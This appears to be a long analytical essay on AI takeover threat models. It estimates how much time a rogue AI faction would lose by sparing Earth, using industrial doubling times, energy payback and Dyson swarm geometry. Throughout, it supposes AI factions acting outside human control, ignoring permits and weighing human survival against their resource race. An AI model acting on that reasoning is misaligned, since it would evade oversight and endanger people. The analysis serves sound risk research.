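# How much time would an AI faction lose by leaving Earth alone, and could that decide a race?

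## The claim, and how doubling turns resources into time

Some researchers expect AI systems to eventually run an industry that needs no human labour, with mines, power plants and factories that build more of the same. Several such systems might exist at once and compete for energy, raw materials and space, first on Earth and later across the solar system. A faction is one of these AI systems, or a group acting as one. Humans live where the first factories would stand, so every faction must decide how much of the planet to use. Would leaving Earth to humans delay a faction enough for it to lose the race to a rival superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that uses the whole planet?

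Leaving Earth alone would not decide a race, according to one argument, because self-replicating industry doubles quickly and Earth is a tiny part of what the solar system holds. A faction that gives up Earth's mass and sunlight would therefore fall behind by only a small fraction of one doubling. But the loss depends on what the faction gives up and when. A mature industry would lose very little time by leaving a gap in its Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun) so that daylight still reaches the ground. A young industry could lose much more if it had to keep its factories off the ground before it had anywhere else to put them.

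Three people have shaped most of this debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. It argues that Earth's sunlight would be less than one part in two billion of a superintelligence's resources, and that an AI with no fondness for anything on Earth would not give up even that. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appears as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, asked for a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks superintelligences might care a little about what happens to humans. Christiano measures the loss in time, and estimates that keeping Earth livable would delay a superintelligence by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt also estimates the delay in Redwood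 Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), and thinks keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI by less than a month.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have since included lost time in their own argument. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It, says that "Refusing to use up the Earth costs time." So the two camps agree that an AI would lose something by leaving Earth alone, and that the loss is small compared with everything it could eventually own. But Christiano and Greenblatt both make an exception for AIs that are racing one another. A loss that wouldn't matter to a faction without rivals might still decide which of two competing factions gets the universe.

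### Industry that copies itself

After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann became the first person to work seriously on machines that reproduce. His simplest model was a machine with an arm and a memory tape, floating among spare parts. Following instructions on the tape, the machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate of itself. Then it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches the duplicate on. Copying the tape gets round an old objection that a self-copying machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Because the machine uses the tape first as instructions and then as something to copy, the tape never has to describe itself.

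Von Neumann's machine had a supply of ready-made parts, but a real factory has to make its own from rock. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would use only local resources to build copies of itself, which could then build further copies. The main difficulty was achieving what the study team called "closure", the system's ability to supply every material, part and assembly step it needs. Without closure, the factory can grow only as fast as deliveries from outside allow.

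No single robot has to pass that test. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry might grow, a whole set of factories does the copying together, with machines making parts for other machines. Industry today already comes close to this, with the large exception that nobody can manufacture workers, as Damon Binder points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). A country that doubled its factories today would have no one to staff the new ones. Robots controlled by capable AI would remove that limit, and output could then go into building more capacity, including more robots.

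### Exponential growth

Suppose each ton of machinery adds new machinery at the same steady pace. The more there is, the more it adds, and the total grows exponentially: it doubles, and then doubles again in the same length of time. That length is the doubling time, T. With K0 for the capacity at the start and K(t) for the capacity after a time t,

K(t) = K0 · 2^(t/T)

With a doubling time T of one year, chosen only for illustration, a seed of 100 tons grows into an industry of 200 tons after one year, 400 after two, 102,400 after ten and about 105 million after twenty (own calculation). Economists usually quote a growth rate g instead of a doubling time. When growth compounds continuously, T = 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so a growth rate of 0.8 per year means a doubling time of about ten months.

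At any moment in such a history, half of all the machinery in existence is younger than one doubling time. A faction that lost half of everything it had would be back where it was a year earlier, whether it owned 200 tons or 100 million. A doubling industry therefore recovers quickly from losses that sound ruinous, and we can express a loss of resources as a loss of time.

### From resources to time, and back

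Let two factions grow with the same T, and let one of them have a fraction f less capacity than the other. Its capacity is then (1 − f) · K0 · 2^(t/T). To reach the level its rival has now, it must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Growing by a factor of 2 takes one doubling, growing by a factor of 4 takes two, and in general growing by a factor x takes log2(x) doublings. The delay in doublings, d, is therefore

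d = log2(1/(1 − f))

and the delay in calendar time is d multiplied by T. When f is small the formula reduces to d ≈ 1.44 · f. The 1.44 is 1/0.693. An exponential industry adds only about 0.69% to itself in the first hundredth of a doubling time, so it needs a little longer than a hundredth to add a full 1%.

If the faction loses 1% of its resources (f = 1%), then d = log2(1/0.99) = 0.0145, or about one seventieth of a doubling. With a doubling time T of one year, the faction falls 5.3 days behind. The table applies the formula above to other losses (own calculations).

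| Capacity the faction lacks (f) | Delay in doublings (d) | Delay if T is one year | Delay if T is 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 13 hours | 1 hour |
| 1% | 0.0145 | 5.3 days | 10 hours |
| 10% | 0.152 | 56 days | 4.6 days |
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 30 days |
| 90% | 3.32 | 3.3 years | 100 days |

The second conversion goes the other way. A faction that starts d doublings late has, at any given moment, the capacity its rival had d doublings ago. Divide one by the other and t drops out:

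(delayed faction's capacity) / (rival's capacity) = 2^(−d)

A faction a tenth of a doubling behind an otherwise equal rival (d = 0.1) has 2^(−0.1), or about 93.3%, of its rival's capacity. That ratio is the same after ten more doublings if both keep growing at the same rate, though the gap in tons grows about a thousandfold. In Binder's larger example, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Here d = 2, so the late starter produces 2^(−2), or one quarter, as much.

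Both formulas assume that the factions are still growing and have the same doubling time. Once industry uses all the available sunlight, a faction with 1% less sunlight cannot catch up by waiting another five days, so the loss is better expressed as a share of resources than as a delay.

### Four steps

Checking the claim takes four steps. The first is to find the doubling time, which is needed to convert between days and doublings. The second is to find how much the faction gives up by leaving Earth alone, either as a fraction of its capacity or as days of waiting. This depends heavily on whether its industry is mature and spread across the solar system or young and still on Earth. The third is to convert that loss into a delay, in calendar time and in doublings. The fourth is to determine how the delay affects the race.

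In the illustrative figures above, the doubling time T is one year and sparing Earth reduces the faction's capacity by 1%. The faction therefore runs 0.0145 doublings, or 5.3 days, late and faces its rival with 99% of the rival's strength. That gap matters very little in a long war of production, but 5.3 days may decide a contest in which the first to arrive takes everything.

### Three losses that look alike

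A lost share of resources, a calendar delay and a lower growth rate are different kinds of loss, and the most common error in this subject is to treat them as the same. With a doubling time T of one year, a 1% loss has a different effect in each form (own calculation). A faction with 1% less capacity than its rival has 99% of the rival's capacity now and at every later date. One that pauses for 1% of a year, about three and a half days, has 99.3% from then on. A faction whose growth rate is 1% lower falls further behind with every doubling, and has 99.3% of its rival's capacity after one doubling, 93% after ten, 81% after thirty and half after a hundred.

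In *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), Lucas distinguished "level effects", which raise or lower an economy's path without changing its slope, from "growth effects", which change the slope, and complained that even sophisticated discussions confuse the two. One of his examples is an inefficiency that costs a country 5% of its output. Removing it over ten years adds half a percentage point to annual growth for those ten years and nothing after that, so it is a level effect even though growth is temporarily faster. It can be hard to tell which kind of effect a policy has, even with data. *The fiscal mix and output*, a note from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, reports mixed evidence on whether taxes and public spending affect the level of output or its long-run growth.

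Ordinary economics misleads most about saving. In the standard model that Lucas describes, a society that saves more ends up richer but does not grow any faster in the long run, because investment cannot increase the supply of labour and each extra machine adds less than the one before. Neither limit applies to an economy that builds its own workers, so saving more makes it grow faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his essay, Binder compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 per year. One reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first has about twice the production of the second. If both continue at the same rates, the gap is about fivefold after four years and elevenfold after six (own calculation, from growth rates of 0.8 and 0.4).

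The time a faction loses by sparing Earth therefore depends heavily on how it does so. If it builds shelters for humans once, it loses part of its existing stock of resources. If it waits while its first equipment travels to the Moon, it starts later. If it sets aside 1% of its output every year for as long as the race lasts, or uses slower processes throughout to avoid overheating the planet, it grows more slowly, and even a tiny reduction in growth compounds. Most published estimates measure the first two kinds of loss, and would badly understate the loss from a restraint that never ended.

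Shares and delays are also easy to confuse. Redwood Research estimates that a delay of up to a month would lose well under one billionth of the resources that AIs will ultimately reach. Against a rival that doubles its capacity every year, a month's delay leaves a faction with 94% of the rival's capacity (own calculation, with d = 1/12). These figures are compatible because the billionth is a share of everything the AIs could ever reach, over the whole future, while the missing 6% is a share of what the two factions can use against each other now.

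The 6% also depends on T, which is unlikely to stay constant. Forethought expects the doubling time to start at about a year and eventually fall to perhaps days or weeks. A faction one month behind has half its rival's capacity when T is a month, and about 5% of it when T is a week. How much an early delay grows depends on what shortens T. If each faction speeds up only as its own industry grows, the late starter stays a month behind, and the gap in capacity widens as more doublings fit into that month. If both speed up on the same dates because they have the same new technology, the late starter stays at 94% of its rival's capacity.

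## How to estimate how fast self-replicating industry doubles

No industry that copies itself without human workers exists yet, so researchers can't measure how fast one doubles. They estimate it from the accounts of today's factories, how products get cheaper with experience, the energy needed to build a power system, and the growth of living things. Estimates based on factory accounts rely on the least new technology and suggest a doubling time of about a year. Some bacteria double in ten minutes, but nobody knows how to run an industry that works like them.

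### Today's factories with robot workers

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining used to make each dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

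From the 2017 tables, the most recent, *The AI Industrial Explosion* computes the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain when it reinvests all its output. An industry can do three things with what it makes: use it up in further production, replace worn-out equipment, or expand. If all of it goes to these uses and the industry grows at a rate g, then for each dollar of yearly output

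1 = materials used up + equipment worn out + g · (equipment needed)

Suppose producing a dollar of output per year requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, uses up 45 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment. That leaves 50 cents for expansion, so the growth rate g is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 per year and the doubling time T is 1.1 years (own illustration).

The real calculation solves the same equation for 398 industries at once, because they depend on each other. A steel mill needs machinery to expand, for example, and the machinery maker needs steel. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same pace without any running short of inputs, and no other mix can sustain faster growth. In that mix, construction makes up about 20% of output, compared with about 5% today, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1%.

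Binder first treats labour as free and then adds the costs one by one. The table shows the results for plants that run round the clock except for maintenance, and for plants that never stop. A robot economy would probably fall between the two.

| Costs included | Round the clock, with maintenance pauses | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 per year (10 months) | 1.38 per year (6 months) |
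| Robots and computers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Also construction delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |

The cost of robots and computers has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that replaces workers earning $30 an hour, and rarely stops, does about $260,000 of work a year. The AI controlling it runs in a data centre, where a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building, could replace more than a hundred workers. The number of workers depends on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with maintenance pauses rises from 11 to 18 months. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*,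 Binder concedes that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth substantially, though he expects that cost to fall quickly.

Ores get worse as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. An economy ten times larger would need roughly three times as much mining equipment per ton of copper. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, which matters far more for machinery, remains plentiful. Declining ores therefore lower the yearly growth rate by only about 0.02.

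Fuel is a more serious problem. People have already burned about half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy five times the size would take more than is left. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. Powering everything with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.45 per year, which means a doubling time of 18 months even before construction delays. With nuclear power, growth is slightly faster, at 0.50 per year. Both options slow growth much more than the table's allowance for energy, which comes from doubling the equipment that mining and drilling need. So the headline range of 9 to 14 months looks optimistic for an industry that avoids fossil fuels and has no better technology than ours. One commenter objected that four hours of batteries would not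 make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

Construction delays matter because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. At 0.8 per year, the economy more than doubles while materials sit in a building site for two years. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and robot crews could perhaps match that routinely. Materials arrive throughout the work, so their average wait is about half the construction time. The table assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which is fairly cautious.

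Estimates for other industrial countries are similar. Across OECD members, leaving out two with distorted data, growth with free labour averages 0.54 per year, and even the slowest, Germany, would double in 1.8 years. How much of the output the owners reinvest matters more than the country. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests only half would double every 20 months. Demand could limit an economy that serves human customers, as one commenter suggested by asking who would buy a car every other day, but an AI faction that builds factories in order to have more factories doesn't need customers.

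### Why the first doublings take longer

The Von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy has far too many shops and offices and far too few machine-tool makers. Binder therefore also modelled the shift from today's mix to the right one, using a simplified 71-sector version of the tables. In this model, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in two more. Machinery and metals grow much faster because they start small compared with what rapid growth needs. Power is already a large part of the economy and takes a lot of equipment to expand, so it limits how fast everything else can grow. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, since most are in use and the rest would be of little value to a factory builder.

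A faction that starts from today's economy would therefore grow more slowly than one doubling a year for its first several years. One that starts with a small set of well-chosen factories could approach the maximum rate sooner, but it would first have to build or acquire them.

Chip production may slow these early years further. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced semiconductor manufacturing, which is very complex and has long lead times, could plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more production capacity can make up for long lead times. He acknowledged that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables. His reply works for an economy that has had time to adjust, but it is less reassuring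 about the transition, when spending more may not get lithography machines built any faster. Another commenter pointed out that older kinds of chip are probably much easier to make in quantity.

Some tasks might also resist automation, but Binder argues that people whom robots replace elsewhere could do them. If one task in twenty still needed humans, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. This assumes that the workers cooperate. An AI faction that has turned against humans, or that no human will work for, has to automate every task before it can grow at all.

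Slow adoption and regulation would affect when growth begins much more than how fast it goes afterward. Binder thinks that companies will take on AI workers more the way they hire skilled employees than the way they adopted cars or trains, and that a ban in one state or country would push factories into a neighboring one. An AI faction outside human control would have even less reason to wait for permits. But governments could slow it by cutting off machine tools, electricity or chips while it still depended on human suppliers.

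Most economists expect nothing like a yearly doubling. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but think the economy will take a long time to respond. Their forecast is for those calendar years, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. It also concerns GDP, which measures the value of what people buy, while Binder counts physical output. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that real GDP growth could even fall during what everyone would recognise as an explosion of production.

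Forecasts that use the same method can also disagree widely. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that used the same formula with different inputs and reached very different conclusions.

The sceptics have a stronger argument from history. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. Growth stayed remarkably steady through most of the twentieth century despite this automation. In Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy likewise argues that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. But all of those machines still needed people to run them. Epoch AI's review *Explosive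 Growth from AI* finds that basic growth models predict acceleration once labour is fully automated, though it allows that other bottlenecks may hold growth down.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. But a race between AI factions with their own industry presupposes full automation, so the economists' doubts bear mainly on whether and when such a race happens, and much less on how quickly the factions' industry would double during it.

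### Old recipes and cheap machines

The yearly estimate keeps production methods that make sense only with human workers. Binder later relaxed this assumption but still used only methods that people have already used at scale. For example, an automated mine needs no head office, truck cabs or payroll department. Removing such things throughout the economy, and assuming fast but realistic construction, gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year.

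Machines could also be flimsier. If the economy doubles every year, output grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long is a negligible part of the whole for most of its life. It makes more sense to build cheap machines that wear out in a few years and put the savings into growing now.

Some of the best production methods for a robot economy are old ones. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern mill and used less machinery per ton. Modern engineers replaced the people with machines because people were expensive. In a robot economy, labour is plentiful and machinery limits growth, so the 1947 mill is often the better choice. Binder used a model to select the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from five sets of US tables spanning 1947 to 2017. Combined with the other changes, this gives growth of 1.7 to 1.8 per year. His more cautious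 central estimate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The comparison across decades is the weakest part of Binder's analysis. Steel and electricity have changed little since 1947, but for many other goods he must compare inflation-adjusted dollar values, even though a machine from 1987 differs from its modern equivalent. He also doesn't recompute how fast the new mix of methods would exhaust raw materials.

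Waiting times also become harder to escape as growth speeds up. Take a single industry whose machines each produce a times their own value in new machines per year, and suppose that a new machine takes a time L to start work. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a · e^(−g·L)

where e is about 2.718. With no wait, g equals a. With a wait of half a year, machines that produce twice their own value each year give g = 1.13, and machines that produce four times their value give only g = 1.71 (own calculation). Doubling the productivity of every machine makes the industry grow just half as fast again. To get from months to weeks, a faction has to shorten its construction and delivery times along with everything else.

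### Learning by building

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also starts from a doubling time of about a year but reaches it by a shorter route. It compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their capital. Value added is a factory's sales minus what it pays for materials and parts. Much of it now goes to wages, but with robot workers most of it could buy more factories instead. On this reasoning, a factory with $100 million of buildings and equipment that adds $70 million of value a year could double in about a year (own illustration: 0.693 × 100/70 = 0.99).

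The method is easy to check but leaves out the suppliers. A single factory can expand by buying more steel at the going price, but if all factories expand at once, the mines and power stations must expand too, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. Binder's tables include those suppliers, and the two methods still give fairly similar results, which is reassuring.

Davidson and Hadshar also look at how soon a robot pays for itself. On Binder's figures, the wages it saves cover its cost in about six weeks. Robots can double that fast only if the factories, metals and power they depend on do too, so this payback time is not a doubling time.

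Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster partly because manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it, a pattern known as a learning curve. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. The percentages below are illustrative (own calculations).

| Time saved at each doubling | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | Doublings before T reaches a week |
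|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 10 years | Never |
| 10% | 141 days | 6.5 years | 38 |
| 20% | 49 days | 4.5 years | 18 |

If each doubling takes a steady percentage less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings would fit into a finite time, ten years in the 10% case and five in the 20% case. Something would run out first, possibly land. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The world uses about 18 terawatts today, so there is room for a little over eight doublings. By then, learning would have cut the doubling time from a year to about five months in the 10% case and eight weeks in the 20% case (own calculation). A young robot industry starts from almost nothing, so it has more doublings ahead of it than the power supply does. Even so, experience alone probably won't make an industry on Earth double every week.

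Davidson and Hadshar rely on more than experience. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories copy themselves, and finally manufacturing becomes precise down to the atom. Moving between phases takes inventions as well as practice. Very capable AI could plausibly supply those inventions, but a learning curve from solar panels or cars is poor evidence of how soon it would. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, covers the case for weekly doubling and the natural limits on it.

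### The energy limit

We can use thermodynamics to estimate how fast industry could double with technology that nobody has built yet. Energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If panels take 100 megajoules to make and deliver 10 megajoules a day, their payback time is ten days. An industry that runs on them can't grow faster than 10% per day, even if all their energy goes into making new panels. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about seven days in this example.

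Energy deserves this attention because it is where today's technology is slowest. Binder calculates that in an all-electric economy running on ordinary solar farms, the power sector takes about 1.6 years to make up for everything that goes into expanding it, while machine-tool makers and steel mills take less than a month. But most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, and panels don't need to last that long if the industry making them doubles every few weeks.

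Binder designed a solar panel that lasts a year. It is a plastic film that unrolls onto the ground, held down with steel staples and weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Its light-absorbing layers, made of crystals called perovskites, are half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours (own calculation from these figures).

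Building the rest of the system takes far more energy than making the film. With panels 1,000 kilometres from the factories they supply and iron-air batteries for the night, the whole system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and transmission lines. If energy were the only limit, the industry could double in about a week.

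But somebody has to build the smelters and chip plants that make all this equipment. An aluminium smelting cell must run for about 16 days before the energy in the metal passing through it matches the energy it took to build, and a plant for power electronics needs about 150 days. In a slow economy such costs spread over decades of production. When industry grows at a rate g, however, its average machine is only 1/g old, so each product has to carry a larger share. Binder's full payback time therefore rises with growth:

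payback time = E + C · g

Here E is the 10.4 days for the power system itself. C measures the energy tied up in the factories and is 154 when time is in days. At the maximum growth rate, g times the payback time equals 1. Solving the two equations gives a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build plants raises the doubling time to 16 days.

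Binder repeats the calculation with and without batteries, and with the power used where it is generated instead of 1,000 kilometres away. The doubling times range from 9 to 23 days. Moving materials between production sites, as when copper ore is made into cable, adds time, but even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays below about a month.

The two-week doubling time covers only power and the plants that build it, and the whole economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential sector. In Binder's tables of existing technology, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the constraint. He thinks better mining and smelting could keep up with fast energy. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which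 have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics. The chip objection is therefore much stronger against a doubling time of two weeks than against one of a year. If a chip plant takes six months to build, the delay would be a minor problem for an economy that doubles yearly, but one that doubles every two weeks would double about a dozen times before the plant was finished.

The energy limit could also move in either direction. Perovskite cells of this kind work in laboratories but not yet at industrial scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Panels of this design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today's power use. Iodine also exists in seawater, though, and other recipes may avoid caesium. If materials took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows,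 the power system with long transmission lines and batteries would generate the energy used to build it in 3.4 days instead of 10.4. Epoch AI knows of no other public study that works out a future technology in this way with explicit assumptions about AI labour, so there is little to compare Binder's design against.

### What living things can and cannot show

Animals and microbes build copies of themselves from ordinary materials, and some can double their populations quickly. Epoch AI mentions that fruit fly populations can double in days. Rat populations with plenty of food and space double in weeks, and the fastest algae double in a couple of hours under good conditions. *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest known bacterium, doubles in about ten minutes.

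Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, explain roughly why bacteria can't double much faster than they do. A fast-growing cell consists largely of ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, and it must use them to make more ribosomes. The proteins in a ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids. At the fastest known speed of 20 amino acids a second, a ribosome takes just over six minutes to make a new set of these proteins (own calculation), which is not far below the shortest doubling time observed. Theory alone gives a much less precise answer, because raising the assumed energy barrier of the chemical reaction from 0.4 to 0.5 electronvolts changes the shortest possible doubling time from ten seconds to eight minutes.

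When energy is scarce, the same chemistry runs very slowly. Some ammonia-eating microbes take between a day and several months to double, and bacteria in the deep-sea crust take years. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes in a rich broth, but the broth has to be made first. Flies and rats likewise eat food that plants spent weeks or months growing, so a population of flies in a jar completely fails the lunar factory study's standard of closure. The doubling times of *E. coli*, flies and rats leave out the supply chain, as a robot factory's would if trucks delivered all its parts.

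Making living material also takes about as much energy as making steel. Mehta and Kondev give a typical yield of one ten-thousandth of a gram of new cell per joule, or 10 megajoules per kilogram, and Binder's figure for making and forming steel is about 13 (own comparison). Bacteria grow quickly because their parts are tiny, their food surrounds them, and deliveries and construction don't delay them.

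Algae are a better comparison for industry, because they run on sunlight and simple nutrients instead of food made by other organisms. But as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, hold a large stable shape or send energy over long distances. Biology shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves in days. Epoch AI calls the comparison weak evidence for anything beyond that, because choosing a different organism can give a different answer.

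Molecular manufacturing would in theory combine the speed of cells with the usefulness of machines. Its tiny tools would put atoms or small molecules exactly where a design calls for them, and could make metal wire or computer chips as readily as a cell makes protein. Binder argues that energy would still limit it. If such an industry stored power overnight and sent it across a continent, it would need roughly as much energy for batteries and cables as his plastic panels do, and its doubling time would stay in the range of weeks. If it used the power immediately where it was collected, the thickness of its solar collectors would become the main limit, and he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

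Nobody has shown how to build such machines, and the energy calculation doesn't help with that. Epoch AI complains that people who expect AI to deliver nanotechnology within a year or two have thought hard about how capable the AIs might be but very little about how difficult the technology is. It proposes choosing a specific machine, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. Until someone does this for molecular manufacturing, a doubling time of days is a possibility to plan for, but there is no good way to estimate how likely it is or when it might happen.

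The table shows what each doubling time would require. The payback column gives the longest energy payback time, counting both the factories and the power system, that allows that doubling time (own calculations, doubling time T divided by 0.693).

| Doubling time | Thousandfold growth takes | Longest energy payback | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 10 years | 17 months | AI and robots do all the work in mining, power, construction and manufacturing. Industry already has the right mix of sectors and reinvests nearly everything. Present methods are enough with fossil fuels; without them, power must get cheaper to build. |
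| A month | 10 months | 6 weeks | Thin, short-lived solar panels work on a large scale. Factories go up in days or weeks. Chips, robots and vehicles double as fast as the power supply. |
| A week | 10 weeks | 10 days | Industry beats Binder's fastest design, which takes 9 days once delays count. Factories use power close to where they collect it, contain very little material and wait for almost nothing. |
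| A day | 10 days | 35 hours | Molecular machines or something equally new replace ordinary factories, and do nearly all their work on the spot. Some living things grow this fast, but no known industrial process comes close. |

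## How to price Earth's sunlight and mass once industry fills the solar system

A faction ready to build a Dyson swarm would give up two things by leaving Earth alone: the sunlight that falls on the planet, and the rock and metal inside it. The sunlight is worth almost nothing to the faction. Giving up the rock and metal could delay it by anywhere from two minutes to a year, depending on what else it can mine. Delays in calendar time below assume a doubling time T of one year, and would be one-twelfth as long if T were one month.

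### Earth's share of the sunlight

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. At Earth's distance from the Sun, D = 150 million kilometres, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πD². Earth has a radius R of 6,371 kilometres and blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR². The share that Earth catches is therefore

πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion, which is also MIRI's figure. By the formula for small losses, a faction that gives up this much light falls 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ doublings behind, or 0.02 seconds (own calculation).

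The figure of 0.02 seconds overstates the loss for most of the swarm's history. While collectors cover only half of the sky around the Sun, the faction can put new ones where they don't shade Earth. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight reduces the faction's income only when the swarm is nearly complete. By then growth is ending, and the faction permanently loses one part in 2.2 billion of its income.

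### Why the gap has to be wider than Earth

The share above is the light that Earth uses. The hole that lets this light through has to be much larger than that share suggests, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Seen from the Sun's centre, Earth would cover a circle about 5,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. If a swarm at that distance had a hole of only that size, a person on Earth would see just a speck of the Sun, and daylight would fall to about 0.003% of normal. Seeing the whole Sun would take a hole about 860,000 kilometres across, with some 30,000 times the area (own calculations).

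The hole also has to move. Dyson pictured a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits" (quoted in Wright 2020, *Dyson Spheres*). A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days while Earth takes a year, so collectors keep crossing the line between the Sun and Earth. The simplest remedy is to keep collectors out of the whole band that this line sweeps through in a year. If the Sun were a point, that band would take up R/D of the sphere, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, and leaving it empty would delay the faction by 32 minutes. That figure holds for a swarm just inside Earth's orbit. Closer to the Sun, the Sun's width makes the band much broader.

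The table shows how much of the sphere a gap removes if everyone on Earth is to see the whole Sun (own calculations).

| Where the swarm is | Moving hole | Delay | Empty band | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside Earth's orbit | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 seconds | 0.004% | 32 minutes |
| Mercury's distance | 0.0014% | 10 minutes | 0.74% | 4 days |
| A tenth of Earth's distance | 0.044% | 6 hours | 4.2% | 23 days |

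The last row matters because a faction may well want its swarm close to the Sun. For a fixed amount of material, a small, hot swarm that catches most of the light extracts the most work, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023).

Collectors on ordinary orbits can't leave the band empty. Every orbit lies in a plane that passes through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses Earth's plane twice on each lap. Wikipedia's *Dyson sphere* describes the "statite", a collector so light that the pressure of sunlight lets it hover instead of orbiting. Statites could stay out of the band permanently. Orbiting collectors could instead turn edge-on to the Sun while they cross the line between the Sun and Earth, which takes about five hours at Mercury's distance. The band then shrinks back to a moving hole, and the time lost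 falls from four days to ten minutes.

The faction could recover most of those ten minutes too. Nearly all the light that comes through the hole misses Earth, and a second set of collectors farther out could catch it. With enough of them, the faction would lose only the light that hits Earth. The larger figures in the table apply if the faction prefers a simpler arrangement and accepts the wasted light.

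### The swarm's heat

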